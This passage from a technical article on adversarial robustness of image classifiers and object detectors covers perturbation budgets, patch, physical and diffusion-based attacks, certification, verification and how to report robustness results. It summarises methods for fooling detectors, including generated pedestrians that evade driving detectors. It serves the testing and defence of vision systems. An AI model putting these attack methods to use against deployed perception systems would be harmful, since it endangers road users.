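The same paper makes the case for small norm budgets, partly because Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote it, had helped start the practice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm limit as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. If a budget is small enough, the correct label certainly stays the same, so a researcher can test a model on a huge number of new images without having anyone label them. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that such work can be useful basic research even if no attacker keeps to the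 limit. He also notes that errors matter for security when they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, and small perturbations can produce such errors.

Resisting perturbations within a small budget is also a minimum requirement for a detector. If a detector fails when every pixel value may move by one grey level, it also fails against any attacker who can make that change, whatever else they can do. Nobody can excuse the failure by saying that the change made the picture ambiguous.

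A model that withstands attacks within a budget can still fail on changes outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues, which other researchers had failed to fool within its L∞ budget of 0.3. They changed only the background around each digit, and the model's accuracy fell to 0% even though people could still read every digit. Drawing a single straight line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of 6 tries and without access to its parameters.

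Both sides can be right, because their conclusions are about different things. A detector whose accuracy collapses after a change of a fraction of a grey level has a real defect, and the norm test is a clear way to find it. How dangerous the defect is on a road or at a border depends on whether anyone can feed the detector altered pixels, which the norm test doesn't measure.

### Changes that a model should notice

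A larger budget doesn't fix the gap, because it starts to include changes that alter the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues study invariance adversarial examples, in which the picture's meaning changes but the model's answer stays the same, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. The researchers turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, and models built to resist such perturbations still classified it as a 3.

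To find such images, they took a digit, looked for the closest digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within the budget. One author also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labeled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of these people agreed on a new label.

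| L∞ budget | Automated changes that altered the label | Handmade changes that altered the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The usual budget for MNIST, 0.3, is too large for a fair number of digits. Random noise of that size often leaves a digit readable, but a person who deliberately fades parts of the strokes can make it much harder to read within the same budget.

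One model came with a correct proof that it would keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any perturbation with an L∞ norm of up to 0.4. On the automated examples, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched what people saw in the altered image only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it matched what people saw 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

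Undefended models did better on this test. Among the examples at 0.3 that had changed people's answers, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, and the adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues agreed on none. The sample is small, but when the team trained a series of models with increasing budgets, those trained with larger budgets also more often ignored changes that altered people's answers.

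Suppose the smallest change that turns a given digit into another has a norm of 0.35. A model can pass with a budget below 0.35 and still fail on larger changes that preserve the digit, such as the altered backgrounds. But a budget above 0.35 allows changes that produce a different digit, and to pass, the model must wrongly keep the original label. No single budget avoids both problems, because changes that preserve the digit overlap in size with changes that replace it.

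A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect one is as hard as solving the original classification task, which makes it unachievable in practice. A distance is perfect if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another. With such a distance and one labeled example per class, every new picture could be classified correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. SSIM and LPIPS can improve on norms, but neither can guarantee that a perturbed picture still shows the same thing.

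How far this affects photographs is less clear, because nobody could train models to resist large perturbations of ImageNet images when the paper appeared. The paper cites work in which changes of 25 grey levels were enough to fool human labelers on CIFAR-10, and a pattern of at most 16 grey levels that made a cat look like a printed shower curtain. Chen and colleagues used 16 grey levels in their transfer tests on detectors. With a budget of 50 grey levels, EBAD could in principle blend in an object that differs from its background by up to 100, by shifting the grey levels of both towards each other.

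### Patches

A patch attack drops the limit on strength and limits the area instead. If M is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p is the patch, the attacked image is

x′ = x · (1 − M) + p · M

The pixels in an adversarial patch can take any valid value, so L∞ does not measure how much the attack changes the image. Winter and colleagues left patches out of their benchmark for this reason. Patches are visible by design, and the relevant properties are their size, their shape and how natural they look in the scene.

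Placement mattered a lot in a test on radar images. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attacked YOLOv5-M, a detector trained to find ships in 256×256 synthetic aperture radar images.

| Patch | Size and position | mAP@50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.9 |
| RobustDPatch | 22% of the image, random position | 92.2 |
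| DPatch | 22%, random position | 90.4 |
| AdvPatch | 15%, random position | 64.0 |
| Attenuation patch | Fitted to the ship | 37.2 |

The two largest patches do the least damage. The attenuation patch does the most, but it subtracts from the ship's brightness instead of covering the ship, so it isn't a pure patch attack. Its average strength is a set fraction of the existing brightness, so its strength is limited as well as its area. In theory, a jamming signal could produce the same effect in a real radar, but the experiment was digital.

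The comparison also favors the attenuation patch, which is placed using the ship's true position while the others are placed at random. Any patch that sits on an object again raises the problem of too large a budget, because once a ship has faded from the picture there is nothing left to detect. Dimming the ship evenly by the same amount would have been a useful control. The rise in false detections from 0.04 to 1.02 per image does suggest that the patch does more than dim the ship, since a fainter ship alone would not obviously cause them.

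### Physical objects

A physical attack has to survive a trip through the world. The attacker prints or builds something, light falls on it, and a camera turns it back into pixels. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, write the detector's input as

x + T₂(T₁(δ))

where T₁ turns the digital design into an object and T₂ is the camera's view of that object. A faint pattern would vanish along the way, so physical attacks tend to use bold ones. The practical limit is whatever the attacker can make, carry and leave in place without arousing suspicion.

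Attacks are hard to compare fairly outdoors because the light, shadows and camera angle change slightly between photographs, and all of these can affect a detector. Lian and colleagues therefore run 23 published attacks against 48 detectors in a driving simulator, which keeps the weather, light and viewpoint the same for every attack. As a control, they also test objects covered in random noise, which shows how much of the damage any strange texture would cause.

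*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaces the perturbation with a whole new object. A language model writes a description of a pedestrian, including clothing and carried items, and image generators turn it into a 3D figure. The program inserts the figure 5 to 15 meters in front of a car in recorded driving scenes, views it from four sides, and checks how confidently two detectors recognize it. One detector uses a camera, and the other uses a camera with LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance). The language model then edits the description, keeps the edit if the result improves, and repeats this 100 times.

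| Inserted pedestrian | Missed by camera detector (YOLOv10x) | Missed by camera-and-LiDAR detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated without an attack | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Best of the random edits | 14% | 35% | 14% |
| Agent-OBJ | 68% | 96% | 64% |

Li and colleagues penalize figures whose size or 3D shape differs from those of 71,073 real pedestrians in the dataset. This penalty acts much like a budget, although there is no original image here and so no δ. Without the penalty, both detectors missed the figure in 80% of trials, but the figure's distance from real pedestrians tripled, from 0.12 to 0.36. A neural network computes this distance from shape alone, so it is weak evidence of whether a passer-by would find the figure's clothes odd. The whole test also took place in simulation, and nobody has built the figure.

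The result still suggests that it is risky to test a detector with small perturbations alone. DINO was barely affected by EBAD and CAA perturbations made for other models, yet it missed 58% of the figures that Agent-OBJ had optimized against YOLOv10x. The two tests measure different things, but resistance to transferred pixel noise evidently doesn't imply resistance to an unusual pedestrian.

### Images made with diffusion models

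Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, let an attacker state the limit in words. The attacker asks for "a photograph of a dog" and looks for a picture that a person would accept as one but that the target model gets wrong. The literature calls such images unrestricted adversarial examples, which is confusing because their meaning is restricted, though their distance from an original is not.

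Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, describe one way to make them:

1. Start with random noise and begin removing it, guided by the text.
2. Partway through, make a rough guess at the finished picture in one to four large steps.
3. Compute the gradient of the attack's loss on that guess, and nudge the unfinished picture in the harmful direction.
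4. Remove a little more noise and repeat until the picture is done.

The rough guess in step 2 matters because the target model can't make a useful prediction from a half-finished picture full of noise. Earlier methods took the gradient directly from the noisy version, and changes that helped at an early step could be useless by the end.

Hu and colleagues also use a norm to keep the picture faithful to the text. They run the ordinary generation process alongside the attacked one and cap the L2 distance between the two results. The cap limits how far the attack can pull the image from the picture of a dog that the generator would have made without the attack. It can't guarantee that the result still shows a dog, for the same reasons that a norm can't guarantee this for a photograph.

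A newly generated street scene has no annotated boxes, so a detector's mAP can't be computed on it until someone draws them. Editing an existing photograph avoids this extra work if the edit keeps each object's outline and changes only its surface. Agent-OBJ also avoids it, because the program that inserts the pedestrian has the pedestrian's exact location.

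## How to report robustness results

Two papers can report the same score under attack even though one detector failed after a change of a tenth of a grey level and the other failed after an attack replaced the whole picture. Good reporting lets a reader tell these cases apart.

### Report distances when the attack has no budget

An attack without a budget should always succeed, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how far it had to move the images rather than how often it succeeded. A curve of accuracy against distance is the most useful way to report this, or the median or mean distance if there is only room for one number.

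The median distance is usually a safer summary than the mean. Suppose a minimum-distance attack finds errors on five images at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The median is 0.3 and the mean is 0.4. If the search gets stuck on the last image and returns 9 instead of 0.9, the mean rises to 2.02 but the median stays at 0.3. Failed searches can also be included in the median as infinite distances, as long as they make up less than half of the images. Leaving them out would remove the images that are hardest to attack and make the model look weaker than it is.

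Carlini and colleagues also allow evaluators to report a success rate if they set and state a perturbation threshold and count any adversarial image beyond it as a failed attack. This rate amounts to one point on the score–budget curve.

The distances have to come from a minimum-distance attack, because an unconstrained attack doesn't stop at the nearest error.

### State the conditions of a bounded attack

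A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues warn that without one, a robustness claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, someone who claims that a detector resists "small perturbations" can dismiss any successful attack as too large. If they claim instead that it resists "adversarial attacks", with no limit on size, anyone can refute them by turning every pixel the same grey.

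Critics of a defense must also keep to its stated threat model. If researchers claim that a defense withstands perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, an attack with an L∞ norm of 0.1 doesn't refute the claim, because its L2 norm on a 32×32 color image could be about 5.5.

| Detail to state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Norm and pixel scale | Confusing an L2 budget of 3 with an L∞ budget of 3 grey levels |
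| Image size | Treating an L2 budget of 1 as equally strict at 300×300 and 1024×1024 pixels |
| Steps, step size and random starts | Taking a short search for a robust model |
| Attack objective | Comparing an attack that relabels one object with one that removes them all |
| Attacker's knowledge | Taking poor transfer for robustness |
| Dataset and scoring rule | Comparing mAP@50 with the COCO average |

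Readers can sometimes work out the pixel scale of a perturbation budget, but stating it saves them the arithmetic. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ImageNet classifiers on attacks that included one with an L2 budget of 4,800. On the 0 to 1 scale, the L2 norm of a perturbation to a 224×224 color image can't exceed 388, so the budget must be in grey levels. It equals 18.8 on the 0 to 1 scale, or a change of about 12 grey levels per value if spread evenly.

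Results with the same perturbation budget aren't necessarily comparable. Nguyen and colleagues explain that published attacks on detectors are hard to compare fairly because the papers use different detectors, parts of datasets, metrics and query limits.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* includes some of the test conditions in the name of its reliability measure, ReM, which is a model's lowest score across several iterative attacks. ℓ∞-ReM with a superscript of 8 and a subscript of 20 means an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 iterations. This notation is compact and much better than "mAP under attack", but the paper still has to state the dataset, the step size and the list of attacks separately.

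Reporting the lowest average accuracy across several attacks can still overstate robustness. Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 to 5 in a set of ten, and another fools it on images 6 to 10. Each attack leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both reduces it to 0%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result across attacks for each image before averaging.

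Detectors have no exact equivalent of worst-case accuracy across several attacks, because mAP is computed by ranking the boxes from all images together. An evaluator could keep the attacked copy of each image with the highest loss and compute mAP once on that set. This may not be the lowest possible mAP, so the evaluator should also report the mAP for each attack.

### Choose budgets that separate the models

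A single budget can hide or exaggerate a difference between two models. *MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense for image classifiers, a network that tries to remove the perturbation from an image before the classifier receives it. The paper compares this network with LDT, an earlier defense that also transforms the image, on CIFAR-10 images with perturbations computed on a different network.

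MAPE's average accuracy was 3.1% higher than LDT's at a budget of 4 grey levels and 105.9% higher at 24. LDT's accuracy stayed above 80% at budgets below 12 grey levels and then fell sharply, while MAPE's dropped significantly only above 16. Testing at only one budget could therefore make the two defenses look almost interchangeable or make one look twice as good as the other.

The 105.9% gap has to be relative, since two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 percentage points. It would fit accuracies of 41% and 20%, but also 82% and 40%. Liu and colleagues also provide a curve of the accuracies themselves, which removes the ambiguity.

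Kang and colleagues ran into the same problem when comparing different kinds of attack. They trained a classifier to resist L2 perturbations, then attacked it by warping the image. The classifier seemed to resist small warps well, but larger ones showed that its robustness to L2 perturbations didn't carry over. To avoid such misleading results, they choose the range of budgets for each attack by a rule:

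- The minimum is the largest budget at which an adversarially trained model does about as well under attack as an ordinary model does on clean images. For their ImageNet subset, this meant within 3 points of 87%.
- The maximum is the smallest budget that either pushes an adversarially trained model below 25% accuracy or produces images that confuse people.

They then double the budget repeatedly, from the minimum up to the maximum. For an attack that overlays a noise pattern, doubling from 6.25 to 3,200 gives ten budgets. They keep the six at which this attack best matches the strength of the L∞ attack at its six budgets.

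They also reduce the six results to one number:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training)

A model scores 100 if it matches the best adversarially trained model at every budget. An ordinary classifier scored 7.3 under L∞ attacks. The rule picks budgets that separate defended models from one another, so it is less useful for comparing undefended models, which score near the bottom. A study of undefended detectors needs much smaller budgets, because the accuracy of many of them has already collapsed at one or two grey levels.

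For most comparisons, a sensible range of budgets starts at zero, which gives the clean score. It includes several budgets at which the models differ, and ends where the weaker models' scores have nearly collapsed and the stronger models' scores have clearly begun to fall. Doubling the budget at each step covers this range with few tests. The largest budgets also serve as a sanity check on the attack, though scores mean little once people can no longer recognize the objects.

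The choice of attacks also matters. Kang and colleagues found that increasing the L∞ training budget from 4 to 32 grey levels raised a classifier's UAR under L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1. But its UAR under L2 attacks fell from 73.6 to 41.9, and its average over six other attacks, including warping and simulated snow and fog, fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Testing only with the attack used in training would have made the larger budget look like a clear improvement.

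### Give both scores as well as the drop

Many papers report the percentage drop:

drop = 100 × (clean score − score under attack) / clean score

The detector with the smaller drop isn't always the one with the higher score under attack. These are the results of Lébé and colleagues on KITTI for the vanishing attack at an L2 budget of 1:

| Detector | Clean mAP@50 | mAP@50 under attack | Drop in points | Percentage drop |
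|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLipSSD | 80.0 | 76.3 | 3.7 | 4.6% |
| LipSSD | 76.8 | 75.9 | 0.9 | 1.2% |

SLipSSD has the higher score under attack, so it is slightly better for someone choosing a detector to use under this attack. LipSSD's score drops less, which matters more to someone studying whether a design makes a detector less sensitive.

The percentage drop can make a bad detector look robust. A detector with an mAP of 2 both with and without an attack has a drop of 0%, but it is useless either way. "A drop of 5%" is also ambiguous, since it may mean five points or 5% of the clean score. If a paper gives the clean score and the score under attack, readers can calculate either kind of drop.

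The clean score also shows how much accuracy a defense loses on unperturbed inputs. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

### Recompute the attack for each model

Each model should be tested on attacked images computed for that model, not on a set saved from an attack on another, even though attacking a large test set is slow. Carlini uses code to explain why in his slides *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary test runs the model on `x_test`, a fixed set of images, while an adversarial test runs it on `A(x_test, model)`, where `A` is the attack and the model is one of its inputs.

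Adversarial images saved from one classifier can make another look more robust than it is. The toy classifier computes s = 3a + 4b − 2.5, and the smallest L2 perturbation that fools it on the image (0.5, 0.5) is (−0.12, −0.16), with a length of 0.2. Adding this perturbation gives the saved image (0.38, 0.34). Swapping the weights changes the score to 4a + 3b − 2.5, which is 0.04 on the saved image. This is still positive, so the new classifier gives the right answer. But it is no more robust than the old one, because the perturbation (−0.16, −0.12), also of length 0.2, fools it on the original image.

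The same thing happens on a much larger scale in the MAPE experiments. The table gives accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attack is the basic iterative method with 50 steps and an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels. Each column uses gradients from a different network.

| Defense | No attack | Undefended classifier | Separately trained copy of the defended model | Defended model itself |
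|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.03% | 3.4% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial training | 58.4% | 61.9% | 29.2% | 15.4% |
| LDT | 73.8% | 71.2% | 46.8% | 0.06% |
| MAPE | 74.9% | 71.5% | 54.4% | 0.11% |

On perturbations generated against the undefended classifier, MAPE beats adversarial training by almost 10 points. When the attack uses the defended model, MAPE keeps almost no accuracy and adversarial training does better.

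Testing with only a single-step attack would have hidden the reversal. Under the fast gradient sign method, with perturbations computed on each defended model, MAPE kept 22.0% accuracy and adversarial training kept 21.4%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that MAPE fails against adaptive attacks. They designed it to resist perturbations made for other networks, and their main result, 71.5%, is valid for that purpose. Quoting that figure as MAPE's robustness without naming the network the perturbations were made for would be misleading.

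Stored images are still useful for measuring transfer if the report names the source model. They can't replace an adaptive attack, and neither can a standard attack with its default settings, which its inventors tuned on earlier models. Carlini and colleagues say that a defense may keep a secret from the attacker only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the model. An attacker could extract AI-Guardian's secret transformation this way.

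Publishing the trained model makes it easier for others to test a defense. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the ICLR 2018 defenses, they spent five times longer rebuilding the defenses than testing them.

### Attacks and certificates bound robustness from opposite sides

A detector's score under an attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case score. A certificate gives a lower limit, which is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within the budget can push the score below a certain level.

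A certificate for the toy classifier requires only simple arithmetic. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, both pixel values lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the score s lies between 0.3 and 1.7. Because s stays positive, no attack within that budget can succeed. With a budget of 0.2, s ranges from −0.4 to 2.4, so it can be negative and the guarantee no longer holds.

Random tests can't provide that kind of assurance. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

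Certificates apply only to the images tested, so they offer no guarantee for a new photograph. They are also harder to obtain for detectors than for classifiers. Lébé and colleagues attribute this to the way detectors compute boxes, remove duplicates and match the results to true objects.

### Median smoothing

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, get around the detector's complexity by treating it as a black box. Their method, median smoothing, works like this:

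1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add different Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation σ of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels.
2. Pass each copy through a denoising network and then through the detector.
3. Match up the boxes from different copies, by grouping them by label and by region of the image and sorting each group by location.
4. For each coordinate of each box, return the median over all copies.

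A perturbation with an L2 norm below ε can shift the median no further than the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the values for the original image, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, those are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. The 2,000 copies are only a sample, so the method has to use values a little further out to reach 99.999% confidence, at roughly positions 100 and 1,900 in the sorted list.

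Suppose the median for the left edge of a box is 120 pixels and the values at those two positions are 112 and 131. No perturbation within the budget can then move the edge outside that range. Each of the four edges has two such limits, which gives 16 extreme boxes. If the worst of these boxes has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box, and the label is the same at both limits, the detection counts as certified.

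A certified AP also has to allow for false boxes. Chiang and colleagues therefore divide the number of certified detections by the largest number of boxes that any perturbation within the budget could produce. These are their results on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | AP, unmodified | AP with smoothing | Certified AP with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7 | 31.9 | 4.2 |
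| Mask R-CNN | 51.3 | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5 | 29.9 | 1.5 |

The guarantee is weak, and obtaining it through smoothing lowers YOLOv3's clean score by a third and requires 2,000 runs of the detector per image. A budget of 0.36 is also small. On a 300×300 image, it would be an average change of 0.18 of a grey level per value, about an eighth of the budget that Lébé and colleagues used on Pascal VOC.

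Chiang and colleagues then attacked the smoothed YOLOv3 with DAG, which lowered its recall by only 1.1%. They conclude that the detector is probably much more robust than the certificate can prove. But their attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might push recall closer to the certified lower bound.

### Verified runway detectors

Formal verification analyzes the network itself instead of sampling its outputs. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, extends the one-line toy calculation to every layer, but it ignores how values depend on one another. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Over many layers, such errors can make the bounds too wide to prove anything.

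Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, applied interval bounds to IoU and tested them on handwritten digits and on runway detection for landing aircraft. Such early methods handled small networks that output one box. Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, extend verification to versions of SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, with runway detection again among the tests. Their program checks an image in four steps:

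1. Compute the lowest and highest value that each network output can take under any perturbation within the budget.
2. Keep every box that could have the highest confidence. If one box's confidence lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and another's between 0.7 and 0.8, either could come first, so both stay.
3. Find the lowest and highest possible IoU of each remaining box with the true box. These extremes always lie at one of 169 combinations of coordinates, so the program can check them all.
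4. Return "robust" if every remaining box is sure to pass, "non-robust" if the bounds show that the detection must fail, and "unknown" otherwise.

The program can split an unknown case into smaller ones and try again. For one runway image, it found a perturbation that cut YOLOv3's IoU from 0.89 to 0.11.

The method handles only one object per image. Brückner and colleagues left interactions between objects in non-maximum suppression to future work. They also replaced max pooling with average pooling to keep the calculation manageable, so the guarantee applies to the modified network.

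Verifying a single image can take minutes, and the evaluation covered 50 images per dataset. With that sample size, a verified share of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The detector got all of these images right without an attack, so a reader has to multiply the verified share by the detector's clean accuracy to estimate the share for the whole test set.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, the report on the VNN-COMP 2025 contest between verification programs, gives an idea of the current scale of verification. Its detector benchmark uses a much smaller version of YOLOv2 and images of 52×52 pixels. The detector passes if it still finds the object with at least one sufficiently confident box. It could do that while also returning a hundred false boxes, so the certificate doesn't bound mAP. A report of a certificate, like a report of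 an attack, has to state exactly which failure it covers.

### Rewriting an incomplete claim

A paper might state that "under attack, mAP falls to 1%". A complete version of that claim might read as follows, with all numbers invented except the size of the test set.

> We tested detectors A (undefended) and B (adversarially trained) on the 4,952 images of the Pascal VOC 2007 test set, resized to 300×300 pixels. We attacked each detector separately, with all of B's defenses included, using white-box PGD on the sum of the classification and localization losses. For each image, we ran 200 steps from each of five random starts, with a step size of one-twentieth of the budget, and kept the copy with the highest loss. We did not round pixel values. Doubling the number of steps changed no score by more than 0.4 points. At an L∞ budget of 2 grey levels (2/255), A's mAP@50 fell from 76.0 to 1.0 and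 B's from 66.0 to 43.0. Neither detector has a robustness certificate, so a stronger attack could lower these scores.

| L∞ budget (grey levels) | A: mAP@50 | B: mAP@50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| 0.25 | 47.0 | 64.5 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 61.5 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 43.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 24.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
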